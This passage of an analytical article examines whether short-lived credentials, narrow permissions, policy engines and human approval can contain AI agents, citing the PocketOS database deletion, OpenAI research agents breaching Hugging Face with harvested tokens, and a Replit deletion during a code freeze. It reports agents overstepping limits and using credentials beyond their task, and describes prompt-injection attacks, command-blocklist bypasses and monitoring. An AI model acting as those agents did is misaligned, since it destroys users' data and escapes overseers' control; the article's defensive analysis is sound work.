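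If this holds up, instructions and software around the model made more difference than any identity control OpenAI has reported on. That would be a reason not to rely on access controls alone. But the finding is preliminary and comes from OpenAI. The company doesn't give the number of runs or the starting rate, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average. OpenAI also attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and to the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another.

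OpenAI also does not name the model it tested. It had stopped running the main research model by 25 July and told Wijk's team that its researchers could no longer use it, so the evaluation may not have included the model behind most of the attack. A hundredfold reduction could still leave a problem in a test of this size. Applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, it would have left seven, and one agent was enough to find the user tokens and share them with the rest.

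In a separate preliminary experiment, OpenAI had a second model review each action that needed extra permission before the action ran. The company says this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. Unlike a token check, such a review judges the action itself.

OpenAI's changes deal mainly with isolation and monitoring. It has removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran and is restricting which outside destinations research systems can reach. High-risk agents must run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the physical machine they run on. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits, and is monitoring identity and access activity more consistently.

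The plan does not introduce a separate identity for each agent or a maximum lifetime for credentials, although the report lists least privilege and strong authentication among the fundamentals of security. The plan's emphasis on isolation is reasonable for tests in which agents should have almost no outside access.

OpenAI is also changing who decides to stop a run. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Automated monitors now examine agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim.

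Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials the agents had taken, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face says serious warnings now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

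## Does expiry limit the harm when the rightful holder misbehaves?

Providers usually shorten a token's life because it might be stolen, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face as a thief would, using other people's tokens. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* cites the risk of leaks. At Appwrite, which supplies server software for apps, access tokens expire by default after one hour on users' devices and eight hours on a company's own server, because theft from a device is more likely.

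When an agent misuses a token issued for its own work, expiry helps only if the token runs out before the damage is done and the agent cannot get another.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depend on. This is the nine-second deletion that Zenity's Ben Hanson cited in his case for "least agency".

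The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

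The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. It also gave access to the rest of Railway's API, including the deletion of volumes, though Crane says he didn't know this. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

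When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but neither Crane nor Railway mentions any injected instruction.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data, and he had restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

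Railway then recovered all the data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the provider's account of the incident. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed this.

The two sides disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, so each one effectively gave administrator access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, though he conceded that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. He also described the token as long-lived. Years earlier, a customer had complained in *Add expiration for tokens*, a thread on Railway's user forum, that tokens for the company's command-line tool never expired. Railway marked the request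 as planned.

A one-hour token would probably have prevented the deletion. The agent would have found an expired token unless Crane had been setting up a domain within the same hour. In this respect the agent resembled a thief, because it found someone else's credential after that credential had served its purpose.

A short expiry would not have prevented the deletion while the token was still valid. A new 15-minute token lasts a hundred times longer than the deletion took, and the agent needed only one request, so the token had to be valid only when Railway checked it. An agent that had received the same token that minute to change a domain could have deleted the volume just as easily.

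Railway's remedy, which gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, works whatever the token's age. The dashboard already allowed this, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions through the API. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so with that delay in place he could have reversed it himself.

### Why renewal removes the time limit

An agent whose work outlasts its token needs a way to get another. Railway's *Login & Tokens* describes a common arrangement for applications that act for a user. The application receives a one-hour access token and a refresh token to renew it. Railway replaces the refresh token from time to time, and each replacement lasts a year from its issue date. An application that keeps renewing can therefore keep its access indefinitely.

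When an agent renews its token, the issuer checks that the request is genuine but doesn't check what the agent did with the previous token. A 15-minute token gives the issuer 96 chances a day to refuse an agent that runs continuously, but the issuer will approve every request until somebody tells it not to.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. That would leave fewer forgotten tokens for an agent to find. But an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and when its token expires, it can renew the token and carry on. Abdelwahab's claim that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools is therefore too strong.

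A company can restore the time limit by capping renewals, as Artis's broker does. A token with life L that the agent can renew n times gives it at most

(n + 1) × L

of access. A five-minute token with three renewals therefore lasts 20 minutes in total, even if nobody notices anything wrong. This suits an agent that files one expense claim. It doesn't suit an agent that watches a mailbox all year, and it fails if the agent can start a new task for itself and so reset the count.

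### Cutting an agent off

If an agent's credentials can be renewed indefinitely, someone has to revoke its access, because telling it to stop is not enough. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a database during what its user had called a "code and action freeze". The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to make the change.

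Revocation is fastest when the service checks the credential online at every call. The service looks the credential up in its own records or checks with the issuer that it is still valid, so once an administrator has deleted it, the next call fails. Railway handles its API tokens this way and says deletion takes effect immediately. However, every call then depends on the lookup.

Refusing to renew a token is simpler because the services that accept it don't have to change, but the current token works until it expires. When a user withdraws an application's access at Railway, the refresh tokens stop working at once, but access tokens already issued can last up to another hour.

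Railway could thus cancel a permanent token like the one in Crane's file faster than the one-hour token it now recommends for many agents. A company that replaces permanent keys with expiring tokens gives a thief less time to use a stolen one, but it may need longer to stop its own agent.

Event signals can shorten that delay. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define a set of messages for the Shared Signals Framework, usually known as CAEP. They cover "human or robotic users". If the company's sign-in system detects that the expense agent is misbehaving, it could send the expense service one of these:

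| CAEP event | What it reports | Possible response by the expense service |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | The agent's session has ended | Refuse all further calls from that session |
| Credential change | Someone has revoked or replaced the agent's certificate | Stop accepting the old certificate |
| Token claims change | A detail in the token, such as a role, has a new value | Let the agent read claims but not write them |
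| Risk level change | The assessed risk is now low, medium or high | Require approval for each claim |

The service chooses the responses in the last column, because a CAEP message only reports a change. A service that checks signed tokens offline has to keep a list of cancelled sessions and check it at each call. Notices also take time to arrive. In one of the specification's sample messages, the session ended 168 seconds before the sender produced the notice. The values are illustrative, but a real delay of that length would matter with a fast agent.

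Support for these signals may also be patchy. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lists the minimum features that products need to exchange them, but doesn't require every product to support every use case. An older OpenID standard for ending sessions across services, back-channel logout, has been final since 2022, but few have implemented it, according to WorkOS's *How to implement OIDC back-channel logout, and why almost nobody has*. WorkOS sells sign-in software and has an interest in such gaps, but if it is roughly right, companies cannot assume that a service will act on a signal just because a standard exists.

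No form of revocation can prevent every effect of an agent's actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. They also consider a purchase request that times out. Revocation prevents the agent from trying again, but the company still doesn't know whether the first attempt went through. It has to ask the seller's service, and until it gets an answer it should treat the item as possibly bought.

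### How many actions fit before the cut-off

Suppose an agent performs r actions a second. Somebody detects the misbehaviour after a time D and revokes the agent's access at once, and a further lag c passes before the services stop accepting its calls. The number of actions it completes is

N = r × (D + c).

If services check tokens offline and receive no signals, c is the time left on the agent's current token, which can be as long as its life L. With an online check at every call, c is close to zero. At ten actions a second, the maximum number of actions is:

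| Credential | Longest lag c | Detected after 1 minute | Detected after 20 minutes | Detected after 6.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key checked online at every call | About 0 | 600 | 12,000 | 234,000 |
| 5-minute token checked offline | 5 minutes | 3,600 | 15,000 | 237,000 |
| 15-minute token checked offline | 15 minutes | 9,600 | 21,000 | 243,000 |
| 1-hour token checked offline | 1 hour | 36,600 | 48,000 | 270,000 |

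The token rows assume the worst case, in which the agent renews its token just before revocation. If revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the average lag is L/2, and the figures in the 20-minute column fall to 16,500 actions for the 15-minute token and 30,000 for the one-hour token.

If the misbehaviour is detected after 20 minutes, cutting the token's life from an hour to 15 minutes more than halves the number of actions the agent can take. But no lifetime brings the total below 12,000, because the agent keeps renewing its token until someone notices. Shorter tokens make the most difference when detection is fast. If detection takes one minute, the one-hour token allows about 60 times as many actions as the key checked online.

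The last column uses a real detection time. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway itself in October 2026, in which engineers noticed an intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit. The intruder was an outside attacker, not a customer's misbehaving agent, so the incident shows only that a technology company can take this long to notice trouble. With that delay, the choice between a one-hour token and an online check changes the total by about 15 per cent.

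Misuse by the rightful holder differs from theft most in how long it can last. A thief who cannot renew a stolen 15-minute token can use it for seven and a half minutes on average, even if the company takes three days to notice. A misbehaving agent that can renew its token has the whole three days, enough for 2.6 million actions.

The rate of ten a second is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted files at an average of about 466 a second. But a single command can delete thousands of files, so the number of calls an agent makes to a service may be a poor measure of the harm. A service can also reduce r directly by limiting how many requests it accepts from each agent. A limit of one a second would divide every figure in the table by ten.

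The formula also leaves out actions the agent has already started or scheduled. If the agent has queued 500 supplier payments for the night, someone has to add them to N or cancel them separately.

### The kinds of harm that expiry limits

Expiry works best against misuse after the work is over. If the expense agent's access ends with each claim and only a new request from the employee restarts it, the agent cannot access her mailbox between trips. Expiry also makes forgotten tokens in old files harmless, which is the part of the PocketOS case it could have changed.

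Expiry only partly limits harm that builds up action by action, such as copying a mailbox or sending thousands of emails. Short-lived credentials reduce the delay between revoking an agent's access and the revocation taking effect, but somebody has to notice the harm first. An agent that makes one wrong payment a week could continue for years on five-minute tokens if nobody noticed.

Expiry does nothing against a single destructive request made with a valid token. Only a narrower permission, an approval step or a way to undo the action would help.

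How much short lifetimes help against misbehaving agents therefore depends on how common each of these patterns is, and we can't tell that from a few well-known cases. Incident reports would be more useful if they gave the credential's age when it was misused, whether the agent had renewed it, how many harmful actions followed, and how long detection took. The public accounts of the PocketOS incident describe one harmful request and detection within ten minutes, but don't give the token's age.

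Companies can measure the lag before an incident by having a test agent make harmless calls at a steady rate, revoking its access without warning, and counting the calls that each service still accepts. If the agent makes ten calls a second and a service accepts another 9,000 after that, the service's lag is 15 minutes.

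## Can an agent's permissions be held to its task?

A permission limited to web domains would have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, whereas expiry could not have, because the agent's token was still valid. If companies could fit permissions that closely to every task, much of the critics' argument would no longer apply, because a manipulated or mistaken agent would have little authority to misuse.

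### Why scope is hard to set in advance

Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone has to decide what access the agent needs. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her parcel hasn't arrived. The shop's support agent may need only the order record. If that record shows an old address, the agent may also need her account history and a way to contact the courier. An administrator who grants only the order record would then block the work, but granting everything that any complaint might require would give the agent far more access than most complaints need.

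Even when the need is clear, the available permissions may be too coarse, as Gmail's are for the expense agent. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 applications from Google's marketplace. The scheduling service Doodle shows only when people are free, but it retrieves whole calendar events, including titles and descriptions, and filters them afterwards. The note-taking app Notability needs only to manage its own backups on Google Drive, but its permission lets it see, edit and delete all of the user's files there.

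The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent goes about it. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for writing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, but the task doesn't require any of the extra ones. They recommend that an agent look for a plan π that is good enough and satisfies

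A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent already has. Only if no such plan exists should the agent ask for more.

Agents don't reliably choose the less privileged tool by themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

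### How two reasonable permissions make a leak

The shop's support agent has permission to read customer records and send email, and it needs both to answer complaints. An attacker opens a ticket containing an instruction to look up the 50 biggest customers and email their records to an outside address. Checking each permission separately wouldn't catch this, because both actions are part of the agent's job. Kim and colleagues list email forwarding among the ways attackers have taken sensitive data in real incidents.

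Several rules would prevent or limit this leak, but each would also get in the way of honest requests:

| Rule | Effect on the attack | Legitimate requests it would obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Email only the address on the customer's record | Blocks the email to the outsider | A customer has lost access to that address, or wants her accountant copied in |
| Read only the record of the customer who opened the ticket | Limits the leak to one record | Someone asks about a gift that another customer ordered |
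| Send no outside email after reading a customer record | Blocks the leak | Nearly every reply to a customer |
| Put only the recipient's own data in an email | Keeps other customers' data inside the company | A gift's recipient needs the tracking number from the buyer's order |
| Get an employee's approval before emailing data from several records | Gives the employee a chance to stop the email | A customer with two accounts has to wait |

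The first two rules together are a sensible choice, since they allow most ordinary replies and the employee can handle the exceptions. But they stop working if the agent gets permission to update contact details. The attacker could then have the agent replace the address on a record with his own before sending the email, and the recipient rule would accept it. To prevent this, the shop would have to check the recipient against the address that was on record before the ticket arrived.

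A company therefore has to review permissions in combination, and an agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes explicit bans on certain combinations, a ceiling for each role, and a program that classifies the task. A ban works well for permissions that no single task needs together, but the support agent needs both of its permissions for almost every ticket.

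Splitting the two permissions between separate agents doesn't solve the problem if the agent that reads records can pass them to the one that sends email. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining, at the design stage, how several agents' permissions may combine. A company can use this analysis to find where it needs an approval step or a check while the agents run.

Limits on quantity can fail in a similar way. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two without either exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which each reserves the item before buying it. The system must check that an item remains and reserve it in one indivisible step, or both agents could claim the last one.

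### Granting permissions for one task

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its user's accounts and gives the agent permissions only as it needs them. The agent starts with none. It submits a plan listing the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope finds the OAuth scopes that would allow each call.

Several scopes may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations a program can request. MiniScope gives each scope v a cost, and sets x(v) to 1 if it chooses that scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

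Σ cost(v) × x(v),

on condition that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan. The user can allow the result once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials, checks each call the agent makes, and forwards only those that the granted permissions cover. When the session ends, it discards every permission except those the user chose to allow always.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about next week's event. The agent gets read-only access and opens the email, which contains an injected instruction to delete it after replying. The agent's new plan needs permission to send and delete messages, so MiniScope asks the user for it. The request for permission to delete alerts her to the problem. The task then stops for lack of permission, so the email isn't deleted, but the reply she wanted isn't sent either.

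The result is "minimal" only by MiniScope's own measure, which treats a scope as broader if it allows more operations. That measure ranks the Google Calendar scope for reading events in general as narrower than the scope for reading only events the user owns, because the general scope allows fewer operations. A cautious person might well prefer the reverse ranking. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best answer. If one scope exposes more data and another allows more changes, a company has to decide which risk it minds less.

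An agent's session can also outlast its need for a permission. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping privilege minimal over a permission's whole life. A support agent that handles 40 tickets in one session could make only authorized calls and still end up with access to 40 customers' records. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws each permission as soon as the part of the task that needs it is finished. Withdrawing a permission stops the agent from reading more records, but the agent may still have the earlier ones in its working text and could put them in an email.

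### Checking each tool call

A policy engine is an ordinary program that checks each tool call before the call runs. It can apply the shop's recipient rule by comparing the address in the call with the one on the customer's record. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has, but don't authorize individual calls by default. So an agent with an email tool can write to anyone unless the developers add a check.

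*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the policy engine on a separate machine, where the agent cannot read or change the rules. The user signs each message cryptographically, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. The engine looks up what that user's role permits, then checks details such as recipients, file paths and web addresses. It blocks any tool the policy doesn't mention.

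This protects only the tools that go through the engine. Kodathala tested two agent platforms with their built-in command, file and web tools on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action without going through the engine. A company has to disable the built-in tools or block their access to anything important.

Limits on an agent can also be lost when permissions pass from one system to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential issued from it allows the agent to send mail without limiting the recipient or the content, so the mail service will accept a message to Bob. Either the service must receive those limits, or another program must enforce them before the request reaches it.

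Tools that run commands are particularly hard to restrict, since one can read, change or delete almost anything on the machine. Companies often try to restrict them with a list of banned commands. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 such lists collected from GitHub, which found ways round 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them, depending on the type of bypass. It is safer to list the few commands a task may use, although an unusual task will then fail more often.

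### Letting a model write the rules

A general assistant receives a different request every few minutes, so people can't write rules for it as they can for a support desk that handles the same ten kinds of complaint. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The model's initial policy permits the agent only to search for that email by sender and subject. The list turns out to require summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes permission to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model restricts posting to that recipient.

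One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model is fooled, it may propose a policy update that adds permission to send email. Before any update takes effect, a solver (a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything another doesn't) compares the new policy with the old one. Progent applies an update automatically if it only removes permissions, and requires approval if it adds any. An update that removes one permission and adds another also has to count as an addition, or an attacker could swap a harmless permission for a dangerous one.

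This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but the approval can still be a mistake. In the example, the legitimate request for more access came from an email, just as the attack did. Refusing every addition would prevent the agent from completing the to-do list, while accepting every one would let the attacker succeed whenever he fooled the model.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that avoids part of this problem. CapScope turns a prediction of what the task will need into a fixed ceiling on the agent's permissions before the agent has seen any project files or tool output. Text in those files therefore can't influence the ceiling, and any agents that the main agent starts get their permissions from within it. But the ceiling can't allow for needs that only the files reveal.

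The user's own wording can mislead a model too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* discusses PAuth, a system that derives permissions from parts of the user's request, and warns that these parts may be ambiguous. Text that the user has pasted in from an outsider may also make the request look broader than the user intended.

### Keeping outside text away from the plan

Other designs try to keep outside text from determining the agent's actions. Zhou and Zhang describe two of them, CaMeL and Fides. CaMeL separates planning from data processing. It plans the steps from the user's request, which it treats as trusted, and an interpreter (a program that carries out the steps) tracks where every value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether the policy allows those values to be used that way.

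For the support agent, the plan might be to read the ticket, fetch the sender's order, draft a reply and send it to the address on record. An injected instruction in the ticket could affect the wording of the draft but couldn't add a search for the 50 biggest customers. If the recipient's address came from the ticket instead of the customer database, the interpreter could refuse to send order data to it.

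Fides gives data two labels, one for how confidential it is and one for how far the system can trust it. The labels follow the data as the agent works, so a summary of a confidential record stays confidential. Someone has to choose the starting labels and decide when confidential data may leave or untrusted data may influence an important decision.

Those exceptions matter because outsiders often give legitimate instructions. A customer who writes "please cancel my order" wants her email to change what the agent does. The shop can decide in advance that customers may request a cancellation and that the agent may cancel only the sender's own order. But it can't set rules in advance for every request that customers might reasonably make.

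Restricting the form of an outsider's answer doesn't remove its influence. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft may leave the company and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" can release confidential data, so the system still needs to check that the source has authority to answer. They distinguish information that settles a choice the user has already allowed, such as a directory entry with Alice's address, from a document that asks for a copy to be sent to Bob too.

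Shi and colleagues, whose own system competes with CaMeL, object that CaMeL requires developers to change an agent's internal design and affects how many tasks the agent can complete. The objection still makes sense, because an agent that can't revise its plan after reading something new loses much of its flexibility.

### What the tests found

Several of these systems were tested on AgentDojo, the set of simulated jobs that Gong and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues also used ASB (Agent Security Bench), which covers ten other agent scenarios.

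| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, rules written by a model | AgentDojo | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | About as many as without it | 6% of rule updates needed approval |
| Progent, rules written by a model | ASB | 70.3% without it, 3.9% with it | About as many as without it | Model calls to write the rules |
| Progent, rules written by people | AgentDojo, rerun for *Bounded Agents* | 0% with it | Under attack: 59.7% in banking, 88.5% in office work | Someone has to write the rules |
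| aiAuthZ | AgentDojo banking, 20 pairs of job and attack | 0% with or without it | Without an attack: 100% without it, 80% with it | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision |
| MiniScope | Generated requests for ten real applications | Not tested | Not tested | 1–6% more time; 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests needed approval |

Progent's results are the strongest evidence that a company can narrow permissions automatically without stopping most of the work. In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by approving every permission the model proposed adding, so the low attack rates depended on the model rarely proposing a harmful one. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every addition, no attack succeeded. Injecting text that told the rule-writing model to allow all tools raised the attacks' success rate only slightly.

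Shi and colleagues ran most of these experiments on GPT-4o, an old model that is more vulnerable to injected instructions than Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. A person who didn't already know which tools to trust might have made the same mistake.

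*Bounded Agents* (2026) used the AgentDojo benchmark to compare Progent with its own system, which records an agent's earlier actions and blocks prohibited combinations. No attack succeeded against either system, and agents completed similar shares of tasks under attack with each, so the comparison doesn't show that tracking earlier actions helps. AgentDojo may contain too few attacks that depend on combining permitted calls to reveal a difference.

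Kodathala's banking test shows how a sensible rule can interfere with legitimate work. The engine allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and password changes, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. That one payment accounted for the whole 20-point fall in completed tasks. This suggests that the test had only about five distinct jobs, so the percentage is very rough. Both models resisted the attacks without the engine, and Kodathala acknowledges that on this test the engine did more harm than good for the model that lost nothing to attacks without it.

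Zhu and colleagues tested whether MiniScope finds small permission sets quickly, not whether it stops attacks. They compared it with having a language model choose the scopes. For requests involving several applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose allowed 12 per cent more operations on average than MiniScope's, and those the open model Qwen3 chose allowed more than twice as many as MiniScope's. Such a request took 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, 4.91 seconds with no permission system and 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

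They also used MiniScope to examine the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services, and found six with more permission than their advertised functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading, but its permissions covered 50 operations, including deletion, when 32 would have been enough. The companies could have narrowed these permissions without knowing anything about a user's next task, so some excess access is easy to remove even though permissions can't be fitted perfectly to a task.

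Progent's failures on ASB fit Gong and colleagues' finding that attacks close to the user's task are the most likely to succeed. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade a travel agent to book a different, legitimate hotel, arguing that even a person couldn't recognise them as attacks. MiniScope also offers no protection when an attacker changes the details of a call the agent already has permission to make.

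### Someone still has to judge what the task requires

Each design relies on somebody's judgement about what belongs to the task. MiniScope relies on the user who approves the scopes, aiAuthZ on the administrator who writes the rules, and Progent on a model and whoever approves its additions. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and related systems and found that every enforcement mechanism among them assumed the policy's author was honest. None dealt with mistakes in the policy.

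Such mistakes are likely because ordinary requests leave a lot unsaid. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives its graders rules for deciding whether a coding agent did more than its user asked. A request to "fix the build" allows the agent more freedom than a request to fix one test. The graders also consider what the user approved earlier and whether the agent could reverse its changes. They can judge from the whole record, whereas a permission system has to decide before the agent acts.

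Agents judge scope unreliably. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted actions nobody had requested, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated the authorized scope, but took them in 17.1 per cent of cases when the researchers removed that statement. They conclude that the agent had been following the wording of the statement instead of working out the boundary itself. An explicit statement evidently helps, but the user has to know the right boundary to write one.

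Even perfect permissions would leave room for error. Suppose a customer has two orders, one lost and one delivered. The support agent reads her record, emails her at the recorded address, and promises a refund for the wrong order. It used the right tools, record and recipient. A stricter rule might require the refund to match an order marked as lost, but the courier's record could be wrong too. At that point, the company is trying to specify the agent's whole job in advance, which is the work it uses an agent to avoid.

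### What an imperfect limit is worth

Supporters can reply that permissions don't have to fit a task exactly to reduce the harm. Let p be the chance that an attack on the support agent succeeds, and R the number of customer records the agent could then leak. The expected leak per attack is

p × R.

If p is 1 per cent and the agent can reach the shop's 200,000 records, the expected leak is 2,000 records. A model ten times harder to fool would reduce it to 200. Limiting the agent to the record of the customer who opened the ticket would reduce it to 0.01 with the same model. These figures are invented, but they show how a rough limit on the amount of data an agent can reach can reduce the expected leak more than a large improvement in the model's resistance.

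The calculation also shows two limits to the benefit. An attacker who can open tickets in 1,000 customers' names would get ten records on average, so the shop has to verify who is writing. When a single action does most of the damage, such as sending a confidential contract to a competitor, R is already 1, and only a rule about that action will help.

The main drawback is false refusals, which can outnumber the attacks prevented. If the shop receives 10,000 tickets a day and one contains an attack, a rule that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of honest requests obstructs about 100 customers to stop one attacker. That may be worthwhile if the attacker would have taken every record, but the refusals also create pressure to loosen the rule. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted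 access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

Experiments with generated requests can't show how companies will resolve that conflict. Zhu and colleagues had models invent both the requests and three months of a user's activity, because few records of real use are public and they raise privacy concerns. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* also generated its tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed way to evaluate these controls and recommends measuring false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

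A company that runs such a system could supply the missing evidence by publishing how many calls its rules refused in a month, how many of those calls its staff later judged legitimate, and how often people approved requests for more access. It could also report how many teams had turned the limits off after six months, and how much an agent could still reach in incidents that occurred despite the limits.

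## Can an owner supervise and stop an agent in time?

Even when an agent's permissions fit its task well, someone still has to make decisions while it works, such as whether it may email a new address. Both sides of the dispute want every agent to have a named owner, such as the head of travel administration for the expense agent. They disagree about whether she can control the agent or would only take the blame for it.

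### What supporters expect of an owner

Supporters expect an owner to do most of her work before anything goes wrong, by limiting the agent's access, which she may later have to explain. ISG Research, an analyst firm, wants companies to decide in advance which actions agents may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which they may never take in live systems.

An owner also gives other staff someone to call. If a bank reports odd payments at night, the person on duty may be able to disable the agent but not know what else will stop working. The owner should know this or have written it down.

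Few supporters want the owner to approve everything. IANS News reported from the Black Hat conference that companies should automate high-volume, reversible security tasks and keep human approval for actions that could disrupt operations or do irreversible damage. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security professionals, describes a stricter version, in which an agent must obtain a person's cryptographic signature before it transfers money, deploys code or opens sensitive data. The signature proves who approved the action, but doesn't prove that the approver understood it.

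### A reviewer's day

Critics doubt that an owner has time to understand what she approves. Suppose one person owns 50 agents, and each asks for 12 approvals a day. In an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each of the 600 decisions if she takes no breaks and does no other work.

People can decide faster than that. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier steps. At the slower pace, 600 decisions would take about 6.4 hours, but few people could keep that up all day. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, in a session of about 20 minutes, and those with the log found the work much more demanding.

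*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers start to trust the output, repeated requests wear down their attention, and they may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. This can go unnoticed for a long time because most requests are harmless, so a careless approval usually does no harm.

Better tools may let one person run more agents without giving her more control over them. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for supervising several coding agents at once. The 16 participants completed more work, ran more agents and spent less effort keeping track of them, but the researchers found no improvement in user control. Participants could tell when an agent needed them but did not always know how to steer it.

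### How well people judge agents' requests

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission prompts. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

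An automated check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The human testers refused only six that the check allowed, so requiring both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic makes the check and published the result to explain why it was turning the check on by default. The testers were working on a practice project, where a mistake would not have harmed them, so an owner whose database was at risk might have been more careful.

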